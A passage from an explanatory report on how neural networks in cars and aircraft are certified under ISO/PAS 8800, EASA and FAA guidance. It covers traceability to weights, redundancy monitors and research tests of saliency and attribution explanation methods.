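These rules require developers to trace requirements down to the AI component, but not to a layer, neuron or weight inside it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this as a shift in focus from the implementation to data and tooling. ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that engineers have already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into measurable targets for the component. According to the paper, they have not done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may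 ask a human to take over. A developer could therefore trace everything correctly to a target that nobody has justified.

### Whether explainability is required

Under ISO/PAS 8800, explainability is a property for developers to consider, and particular explanation methods are optional. According to Ansys, a maker of engineering software, developers deriving requirements assess whether properties such as robustness and explainability apply. If explainability applies, they can write a requirement for it, which they must then verify like any other. Otherwise, they don't have to produce an explanation. The requirements that Hawkins restates cover the derivation of requirements, design, data and verification, and none mentions explanation.

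ISO discusses safety-related properties, including explainability, in Annex D. All eight annexes are marked "informative", meaning that they give guidance and contain no requirements. Explanation methods appear in Annex G. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft places saliency maps and "interpretable latent features" (readable values inside the network) under safety measures for training, next to data augmentation. ISO thus groups them with ways to improve a model, but a developer could still cite their results as evidence.

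Annex F, "Identification of software units within NN-based systems", comes closest to addressing the inside of a neural network (NN). If engineers could identify such units reliably, they could apply some of ISO 26262's unit-level methods to them. But this annex is also only informative, and the instability that Salay and colleagues describe would apply to any unit whose function emerged in training.

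*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standards demand more than this suggests. All four authors work at NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety analysis that identifies AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies. The standard describes these as steps in a causal chain from a triggering condition, such as glare, to hazardous behaviour. SHAP, the explanation method that appears most often in research on automated driving, scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. Even accurate scores give only a ranked list of features, which does not show what caused what.

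Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria from four publications, including the three ISO documents, and scored six kinds of explanation method by the type of output each produces. Structural causal models, which represent causes as arrows between variables, satisfied 16 criteria fully and three partly. SHAP failed nine criteria, and GradCAM, a popular saliency method, failed 14.

Priyadershi and colleagues are right that a ranking is not a causal chain, but this does not establish that the standards require causal explanation methods. They read the clauses as requiring causal evidence in a strict statistical sense, and acknowledge that other readings would be more neutral between methods. Engineers can also analyse causes with older techniques, such as fault trees, without explaining the network.

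Their own causal model did poorly as well. They tested it on 1,996 driving clips with seven kinds of image disturbance, and it linked only three of the seven to errors in the planned path, or four with a looser statistical threshold. When they tried to infer the cause of a failure from its later effects, they were right 30.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common cause would have been right 30.8% of the time. The model related disturbances to driving behaviour without representing the network's weights, so even a perfect version would not have narrowed the gap in code-level traceability.

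### Related standards and what is changing

ISO 21448 has its own traceability rule. Priyadershi and colleagues cite a clause on tracing between triggering conditions and the insufficiencies they expose. Such tracing helps an engineer record that glare makes a detector fail, but not which part of the detector fails.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers AI in safety functions across all industries. Its catalogue entry lists "explainable AI" as a keyword, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC planned a successor, TS 22440, that would contain them. The safety consultancy exida (2025) expects TR 5469's content to become requirements in the next version of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety.

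ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving systems, applies ISO/PAS 8800 in one of its annexes. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. An explanation can support that case if the developer shows why it is relevant and reliable.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and in October registered the first two parts of a series of standards to follow it, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define terms and concepts. Part 2 will set general requirements for all kinds of AI, and later parts can refine them for particular methods, such as machine learning. If ISO ever makes an explanation method mandatory, it will probably do so in one of those later parts. The responsible working group also began two supporting documents in June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*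 and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

Regulators are at an early stage too. A United Nations group is drafting a reference document on AI in vehicles. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July proposal to that group, would reorganise the draft and define which uses of AI it covers.

Companies have little established practice to copy in the meantime. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed industry professionals and researchers for their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*. They found that some individuals knew ISO/PAS 8800, but formal company-wide frameworks for conforming to it were largely absent.

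### One requirement, from the road to the weights

Hawkins gives the example of a camera-based detector for road signs. Engineers first decide how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. They then derive a requirement from that limit, the number of images the camera takes of each sign, and the distance the car needs to stop comfortably. A reviewer can follow the steps from the limit to the requirement.

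| Link | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Safety requirement | The component detects stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres |
| Machine learning requirement | Mean average precision is at least 0.90, over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obscuration and damage |
| Data requirements | Images represent the vehicle's camera, show only signs found on UK roads and cover every viable combination of conditions |
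| Development log | Reasons for the type of model, the training methods and the choice among candidate models |
| Verification | Results on a dataset made by people outside the development team, with extra images of extreme conditions |

Mean average precision combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates the signs. It is the single measure used for three safety requirements, which cover missed signs, false detections and position. A good result on one could hide a poor result on another, so the developer has to justify why a score of 0.90 is enough to satisfy all three.

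The links to the data are easier to check. The team starts with about 52,000 images from German roads, removes signs that the UK does not use and adds synthetic images where too few real ones show heavy rain. In verification, the chosen model meets its required score up to a haze level of 0.5. If it fell short above that level, the developer would have to report the limit to the engineers responsible for the wider system, who could restrict driving in fog.

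However, the team starts training from the weights of an autonomous truck's network, reasoning that the two vehicles face similar driving scenarios. The data checks cover the sign images but not the images used to train the truck's network, so a reviewer who traces the data still can't account for everything that influenced the final weights.

The link to the weights is missing. Suppose the detector often misses signs that are half hidden by leaves. A reviewer can check whether the training data contained such signs and whether anyone tested the detector on them, but no record links the 80-metre requirement to the parts of the network that handle partly hidden signs. The usual remedy is to add images, retrain and test the whole detector again.

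ISO/PAS 8800 also requires verification to give confidence that the system has no unintended functionality. A link to the weights would be most useful here. If nearly every stop sign in the data stands on a similar pole, the detector might learn to rely on the pole. It could then pass the tests but miss a sign fixed to a wall.

A requirement to detect pedestrians at a stated distance would follow the same chain, but its link to the data would be weaker because nobody can list everything a pedestrian might look like, as British regulations do for road signs. Salay and colleagues suggest partial specifications for such cases. For example, engineers could use the specification that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall to reject some false detections.

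### How the automotive demand differs from aviation's

Unlike an applicant to EASA, a car developer can follow ISO/PAS 8800 without explaining the network at all, if the rest of the assurance argument is convincing. The ISO document's contents list has no clause on explaining outputs to a driver, whereas EASA has objectives for explaining them to pilots. The automotive requirement is more explicit about causes, because the safety analysis has to identify the errors and insufficiencies that could lead to harm.

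ISO does not restrict its specification to particular vehicle functions, whereas EASA initially imposes a DAL C limit. A carmaker could therefore apply the ISO specification to a network whose failure might kill someone, with no added duty to explain the weights.

Joyce and colleagues propose that aerospace developers use ISO/PAS 8800 until their own industry has an equivalent. The specification would help them organise evidence about data, tests and known weaknesses, but they would still have to meet EASA's explainability objectives separately.

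## Getting a network approved without explaining its weights

Both EASA and ISO let a developer argue for the safety of a network whose weights nobody can explain. Engineers disagree about how far a certifier should trust such an argument. Some hold that nobody can assure a design that its designers can't explain. Others would accept good evidence about the network's behaviour and data, combined with a surrounding system that limits the harm the network can do.

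### The case for demanding an explanation

In April 2021, the joint committee responsible for ED-324/ARP6983 published a statement of concerns about AI in aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise one concern as the possibility that designers and users may find a network's behaviour hard to interpret or justify, which complicates both assurance and acceptance. EASA and the FAA have endorsed the committee's concerns. Also in 2021, a French research project called DEEL analysed the obstacles to certification in a white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. Dmitriev and colleagues cite it when they describe lost traceability as one part of a wider "explainability challenge". According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA's roadmap contrasts AI with normal practice, in which a designer can readily explain every aspect of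 a system.

These concerns are about untested inputs. A reviewer who reads `return altitude > 2500` knows what the function will return at 31,417 feet, even if nobody has tested that altitude. For a network that nobody can read, tests support only a statistical claim, and a rather weak one. If a network passes all of *n* independent tests, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate under the same conditions is below about 3/*n*. Claiming less than one failure in a million therefore takes about three million tests.

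Luettig, Akhiat and Daw set themselves that target in *ML meets aerospace* (2024). Their network identifies the colour of LEDs from their electrical behaviour, to check that the manufacturer fitted the right ones in an aircraft's emergency lights. They had 1,600 measurements from 80 LEDs and used most of the measurements for training. Even if all 1,600 had been independent and kept out of training, a perfect score would only have supported a claim that the error rate was no more than about two in a thousand.

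### The case for judging behaviour

Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace says his company verifies each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however it is implemented. He told a conference panel, described in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), that a pilot cares only that the function works and gives an alert if it fails. Ford sees no need to reinvent assurance. The FAA is less sure, and its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

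Ford's colleague Darren Cofer goes further in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). He calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" to networks, because neither a weight nor a line of inference code represents a design choice made to meet a requirement. If so, trace links for a network would be paperwork with no content. This is a good argument against demanding the links, but certifiers still need the assurance that the links were meant to provide. On the same slide, Cofer asks how anyone can show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour.

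Ford also points out that a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input. This makes tests repeatable, but it doesn't show how the network will respond to an untested input.

The FAA has described to industry the measurements it wants. Applicants are to write requirements based on six characteristics of the trained model and show that the deployed system meets them:

- **Precision:** how closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data.
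- **Behaviour:** what the model outputs, both inside and outside its ODD.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error in its predictions.
- **Level of confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good an output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Engineers can measure all six without examining the weights. The second is defined oddly, though. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA counts an output as unintended behaviour when the input lies outside the ODD. The stray maintenance check in the altitude function would cause wrong outputs at normal altitudes, so this definition would class them as ordinary errors. The measurements would reveal them only if the data included flights with the maintenance flag on.

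The FAA and EASA take positions between the two camps. Under the FAA's principles, AI decisions should be traceable to requirements, and people should be able to either understand or oversee them. EASA expects additional safety measures where full insight into a model's logic isn't achievable. Neither authority requires a complete explanation, so the argument is about what an applicant can offer instead.

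### The cruise-level network

The Collins function that suggests cruise altitudes shows what the FAA agreed to accept. Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so a failure would have only minor effects and the function is rated DAL D. Ford said the function added no new capability and was meant to test the certification path, which took more than a year of direct work with the FAA.

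Collins began with a white paper containing three kinds of evidence, none of which required explaining what any weight does. The paper described the network's architecture, intended use and ODD. It explained how the team collected and prepared the training data, and which tools and settings they used for training. It also gave test results on accuracy, reliability and the function's other requirements.

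The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the regulations. They recorded the agreement in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The FAA uses issue papers to resolve new certification questions case by case. This one applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. It establishes the means of compliance, but a product that uses the network must still be shown to comply.

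Engineers can in principle run the conventional algorithm that the network replaces on any input and compare the answers. For a network that detects aircraft in camera images, they have no such algorithm and can only compare its answers with labelled examples, so the evidence that was enough for Collins would be weaker for this network, even at the same DAL.

EASA has also begun handling individual applications, using project-specific conditions based on its Concept Paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing in about 2025, expected the first formal European approvals by the end of that year.

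### What DAL D leaves out

Dmitriev and colleagues worked out on paper why a network can meet DO-178C at DAL D. In their workflow, engineers train the network as part of system development and hand the finished model to the software team to turn into code. The network's written requirements then count as both system requirements and high-level software requirements, so the trace between those two levels holds automatically.

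As with ordinary software, the software team tests the compiled code against the requirements with normal and abnormal inputs, checks that it runs properly on the aircraft's computer, and shows that the tests cover every high-level requirement. Since DAL D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, Dmitriev and colleagues met every applicable objective without replacing any.

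This success is weak evidence on whether explanations matter, because ordinary software can also be approved at DAL D without one. Cofer describes DAL D as treating software as a black box, covering very little about implementation and nothing about unintended function. For a network, he suggests adding the ODD, the training and verification data, and a basic description of the architecture.

### Two networks in place of a trace

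DAL C is harder to meet than DAL D because the objectives for low-level requirements also apply. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues tried to meet these objectives with a camera system that reads airport signs. They had already taken one version, which only informs the pilot, through DAL D. The DAL C version can support a cockpit warning or automatic braking if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission.

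They analysed 23 of the objectives that DAL C adds. They left out those for source code and for supporting processes such as planning, which they considered no harder to meet for a network.

| Treatment | Objectives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Low-level requirements comply with high-level ones; high-level requirements are verifiable |
| Tested on the trained network instead of the compiled code | 4 | Code complies with low-level requirements and is robust |
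| Justified by the architecture | 5 | Low-level requirements trace to high-level ones; tests cover every statement |

Their detailed analysis attributes only four objectives to the architecture. Two are in the table, and the others are identifying derived low-level requirements and showing that tests cover the low-level requirements. All four concern tracing or coverage, so the architecture was needed to meet exactly those DO-178C objectives that a network does not meet by itself.

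Some of the 14 are weaker than they appear. The team again treated the trained networks as the low-level requirements, and tested them to show that they were accurate and consistent. Reviewers could trace the data, however, because the team wrote requirements for airports, weather, time of day and camera position, and tagged images with the requirements they meet.

The architecture consists of two different networks and a monitor that compares them.

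| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Core | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people built the two networks. Each network draws a box around a sign and names the sign's class. If the classes differ, or the boxes overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that, because of this protection, the whole system can achieve DAL C with each network developed only to DAL D.

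The monitor measures overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The minimum is 0.32, so two boxes of the same size could be offset by about half their width and still pass. The team chose this figure to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and did not base it on how large an error would be dangerous. The statistics behind it also need checking, because the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.54 for the overlap scores, which is impossible for values between 0 and 1.

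The bigger question is whether the networks fail independently. Suppose each misreads one sign in 100. If the errors are independent, both networks will misread about one sign in 10,000. If both have trouble with the same snow-covered signs, they could fail together on almost one sign in 100, and the monitor would miss every case in which they gave the same wrong answer. Dmitriev and colleagues measured how far the boxes diverge, but the safety argument depends on how often the networks are wrong together. All their images came from simulators, so a condition that neither simulator reproduces could cause both networks to fail. Luettig and colleagues warn that nobody has proved redundant learned components stay independent.

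An explanation method could help here without restoring traceability. For example, if it showed that both networks recognise a sign mainly by its yellow border, engineers would know that the networks provided less redundancy than they had seemed to.

An applicant would also have to persuade the authorities to accept DAL D for each network. Neither the FAA nor EASA lowers the required rigour just because a network is one part of a larger system. Redundancy is a better reason to lower it, and a familiar one in aviation, but the approach comes from a research study and no authority has ruled on it.

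### Replacing the list of objectives

Dmitriev and colleagues keep DO-178C's objectives but exempt the network from a few of them. The Overarching Properties, which a working group developed with NASA and the FAA, are three properties that replace all of those objectives. An applicant can use any convincing argument to show that a product has them. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions of the properties from Holloway. The altitude function shows how they differ.

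| Property | What the applicant must show | The altitude function |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour correctly and completely captures the desired behaviour | Holds if the crew need to know when they are above 2,500 feet |
| Correctness | The implementation behaves as defined, under foreseeable operating conditions | Holds while the maintenance flag is off |
| Innocuity | Any part that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact | Fails, because nobody required the maintenance check and it can silence the indication |

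Innocuity is more lenient than tracing in one way, because an unjustified part may stay if it is harmless. A reviewer can list the unjustified parts of ordinary code and consider each one, but can't do this for a network because nobody can tell which weights the defined behaviour requires. Intent and correctness are also hard to show, but a developer can at least support them with requirements, data and tests.

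Paul and colleagues, most of them at GE Aerospace, wrote their report for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy. They apply the properties to a hypothetical DAL A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras feed three perception units, each with its own network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management system combines the estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

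Their argument for innocuity avoids the network's parts altogether:

1. The safety assessment identifies every way in which the component's behaviour could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
2. Requirements on the component, or on the equipment that uses its output, mitigate each one.
3. Therefore no part of the network can cause an unacceptable impact.

The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the first premise. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove an assessment has found every failure condition. A list of hazards is easier to review than a file of weights, but it contains only the hazards somebody thought of, and innocuity is supposed to rule out unwanted behaviours that nobody imagined.

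They do include one general hazard, that a network gives a wrong answer for a normal input. Since the network can't detect this, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. As in the sign reader, this check fails if the networks make the same mistake. The example network's average squared error was four to six times as large at night as in other lighting. Unless the three networks differ in how they handle darkness, they could agree on a wrong position. Paul and colleagues present the redundancy as a simple illustration, and other mitigations are possible.

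The example network is tiny, with 160 neurons before its two outputs and input images of 8 by 16 pixels. Paul and colleagues made their argument without explaining the network's weights because they wanted it to work for networks in general. They leave open whether some explanation of the design could strengthen it.

Luettig and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their emergency lights, also at DAL A. They named five sources of unintended behaviour, including unfamiliar inputs and incomplete data, and gathered evidence on each. They marked a gap in their argument because they could not tell whether the list was complete.

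Their tests show why the gap matters. The network that identifies colours made no mistakes on its training and validation data, but when they connected motors or left a socket empty, it still always named an LED colour, mostly with complete confidence. A second network, meant to screen out unfamiliar inputs, caught the motors and empty sockets. But it let through a different type of green LED that turned up in a temperature test, because the LED's electrical behaviour was so similar to a blue one's.

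An inventory of what each network responds to would have let them check their list of five against it. It could have shown that the colour network cannot output "none of these". It would probably not have revealed the problem with the green LED, because the two kinds of LED looked alike in the measurements. Explaining the weights would not have fixed that problem, since the fault was in the choice of what to measure.

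### Where DAL A and B stand

Cofer thinks some networks could already reach DAL A if they have only a few well-defined numerical inputs with known limits and the developer can justify the absence of unintended behaviour. To justify this, he suggests mathematical reasoning, extremely dense testing or formal methods, which engineers have begun to use on collision-avoidance networks. Dense testing is realistic only for very small inputs. Three inputs with 100 values each make a million combinations. An image of 8 by 16 black-or-white pixels has about 3 × 10³⁸.

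For complex networks such as those that process images, Cofer's answer in 2023 was "not yet", and official positions have changed little since. ED-324/ARP6983 stops at DAL C because its committee could not agree on initial guidance for DAL A or B. The FAA's research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes and concludes that assurance methods still need significant advances. It covers a project that ended in September 2024, so it is weaker evidence about methods developed since then. The techniques it assesses include run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the network during operation and switches to a safer alternative when necessary.

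Monitors and redundancy help most when the system can safely do without the network. If the sign reader's monitor rejects an output, the crew can still look out of the window. In the runway system, Paul and colleagues classify the loss of steering data as catastrophic, just like misleading data, so switching the networks off would not be safe. The developer would need a fallback that can keep the aircraft on the runway without them. If the fallback is good enough, the network is less critical and an applicant can argue for a lower DAL. Otherwise, the applicant needs confidence in the network itself, and the authorities have not agreed what evidence would provide it.

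## Testing a post-hoc explanation before accepting it

An applicant who needs to justify confidence in the network itself may offer post-hoc explanations as evidence. These are easy to produce and often look convincing even when they are wrong. EASA's EXP-17 does not settle how to show that an explanation is valid, but researchers have developed tests that an assessor could use. The original experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and most used image classifiers that are now old. Later results, up to 2026, have mostly refined the tests.

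### What the main methods compute

Most of these methods give each input a score for its contribution to the output. For example, an invented aircraft detector has two inputs, each between 0 and 1: *c* is an object's contrast against the sky, and *m* is its movement between frames. Its output is the smaller of *c* + 2*m* and 1. An engineer wants to know why the output was 1 when both inputs were 1.

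Gradient saliency measures how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. Here the output has levelled off at 1, so both scores are 0.

LIME, a form of local approximation, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on many altered copies of the input and uses the weights as scores. If the alterations are small, the model outputs 1 for every copy, and both weights are again 0. LIME usually alters photographs by hiding whole patches.

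Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline that stands for missing information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradients along the way. The score for input *j* is:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xⱼ dα

In this formula, *f* is the model's output, *x* is the input, *b* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of zero contrast and movement, the detector's output rises only over the first third of the path. The gradients there are 1 for contrast and 2 for movement, so contrast scores 1/3 and movement scores 2/3.

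An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output when the inputs are added one at a time, in every possible order. Whichever input comes first raises the detector's output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1/2. SHAP approximates these values because the number of orders soon becomes unmanageable as the number of inputs grows.

| Method | Contrast | Movement |
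|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, with small alterations | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every row is correct by its own definition. The gradient describes how the output responds to small changes to this input, while integrated gradients and Shapley values divide up the output's difference from a baseline. An applicant who submits such scores should therefore state what they measure.

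### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of an image classifier with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout.

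"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanation methods on networks trained with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of those labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model.

Integrated gradients maps still showed a bird's outline after several stages of randomising the network's weights, although the positive and negative scores were scrambled almost at once. The outline remained partly because the method multiplies each averaged gradient by the input's difference from the baseline, which keeps the input image visible in the map whatever the weights are. A reviewer who judged the maps by eye could have accepted an explanation of a network that randomisation had ruined.

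The test is less decisive than it first appeared. Binder, Weber and colleagues proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that a map of random noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also showed why a faithful map may stay partly unchanged. If the lower layers ignore a patch of lake, randomising the layers above them cannot make the lake affect the output. An assessor can avoid much of this second problem by randomising every layer. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results also depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed to have a known right answer.

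Recent papers give the test a more limited role. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient.

The choice of similarity measure can also decide the result of the test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), maps of one kind made before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests that the weights hardly mattered. But the overlap between their top 10% of image patches was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that maps from LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, kept a structural similarity of about 0.86 on two networks. Both methods take their patches from the image, so the outlines remain even when the ranking of the patches changes. The assessor should choose the measures before seeing any maps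 and include the overlap of the highest-scoring regions, because people look at those regions.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the test from classifiers to object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. The airport sign reader is also a network of this kind.

### Removing the highlighted inputs

If an explanation is right about which pixels matter, removing them should change the output. In a deletion test, the assessor replaces pixels with a neutral value, starting with the highest-scoring, and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. The output should rise quickly if the explanation is right.

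However, an image with many pixels removed is unlike anything in the training data, so a network may fail on it whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, and a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, but the original network had never learned to use it in that form.

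Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). The tester removes the pixels that an explanation highlights from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and checks how much accuracy it loses. If the explanation is good, the loss should be large. They tried 18 variants of explanation methods on three datasets, training five networks for each setting. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many maps made from noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

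*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a smaller experiment in which integrated gradients also performed poorly. Removing up to 70% of the pixels that the method ranked highest did not reduce a retrained network's accuracy. The same was true of a version of SHAP.

ROAR has a serious drawback in certification because it measures a newly trained network instead of the frozen one that will fly. It shows whether the highlighted pixels carry information about the right answer, but not whether the applicant's network uses them. For example, the applicant's network might rely on one wing of an aircraft while the retrained network learns to use the other.

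The score can also improve for reasons unrelated to any network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps before scoring them. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but in the 2026 version of their paper it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the removed area appears to be responsible. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when they removed scattered random pixels covering half of each bird photograph, but only 28% when they removed one random rectangle of the same area.

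A deletion test on the frozen network, which removes the highlighted region and measures how much the output changes, is more relevant to an assessor. Filling the removed region with blurred image content, as Binder and colleagues did, keeps the images closer to normal ones. The assessor should also remove random regions of the same size and shape. If removing the highlighted region changes the output no more than removing the random ones, the explanation has not identified what matters to the output.

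### Comparing different methods

Engineers often run several explanation methods, hoping they will agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. Their simplest measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common. Stricter measures also require the inputs to have the same rank or the same sign. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top patches. But the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad,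 which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001.

Such figures mean little unless they are compared with chance. One dataset had only seven inputs, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two sets of five chosen from seven share at least three members, so feature agreement could not have fallen below 60%.

Practitioners had no good way to settle disagreements between explanation methods. In 86% of responses to an online study, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Newer work still finds such disagreements. *qZACH-ViT* shows methods highlighting markedly different parts of a medical image for the same prediction.

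Disagreement between methods does not prove that any of them is wrong, as the invented detector shows. Agreement is also weak evidence that an explanation is correct. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide and reveal patches of the image, so they may share the same errors. A developer can also train a network so that explanations of it agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work in different ways and the assessor has stated the claim in advance, for example that a detector recognises a stop sign by its face and not by its pole.

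Explanations can also differ between two equally good networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If *a* and *b* nearly always rise and fall together, one network may rely on *a* and another on *b* with the same accuracy. A faithful ranking must then differ between the two networks, unless it leaves *a* and *b* unranked. Neighbouring pixels are usually correlated, so a saliency map that changes after retraining does not by itself show that anything important has changed.

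### Planting a defect

For a certifier, the most relevant test is whether explanations help people find a fault that nobody has told them about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks with deliberate faults to test this (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children in one age group, so that the network learned to use the tag instead of the bones. In other networks, the false clue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as defective if adding the clue moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the clue's class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

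Each saliency map's score was its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the clue, with 1 being a perfect match. When the image contained the tag, the maps highlighted it for both defective networks and sound networks that ignored it. On a dog-breed task, integrated gradients scored 0.79 for the defective network and 0.77 for the sound one. The gap was wider on the hand X-rays, at 0.67 for the defective network and 0.46 for the sound one. All the saliency methods did poorly with the blurred background, because blur is a property of the image and not an object that a map can highlight.

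An assessor who doesn't know about the tag may only have images without it. On such images, maps from the sound and defective networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four saliency methods. The paper's rule of thumb treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two networks' maps differed. This gives some support to *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown false clues. But a certifier normally has only one network and no sound version to compare it with.

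The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw an explanation. TCAV, one of the explanation methods, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. The table gives the median answers.

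| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Defective network, no warning | Defective network, warned about possible false clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led the typical participant to reject the defective network. People who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores trusted it one point less than the sound network, but their median rating was a neutral 3, which is far from enough to stop a certification. After the warning, only TCAV led people to reject the defective network.

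In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) extend earlier tests on simple logic problems, where researchers can work out exactly which inputs a classifier needs. Every saliency method they had analysed missed some necessary information in at least some scenarios.

### What a score cannot prove

Passing these tests still doesn't justify every conclusion that people draw from a score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who uses a score to infer how a model would behave if one input changed. They might ask whether raising the input would raise the output, or whether changing it would matter at all. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

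- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- The method is linear. If a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, every input gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- The input can vary continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question.
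- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the example with simple bends elsewhere. Moderately large networks of rectified linear units meet this condition.

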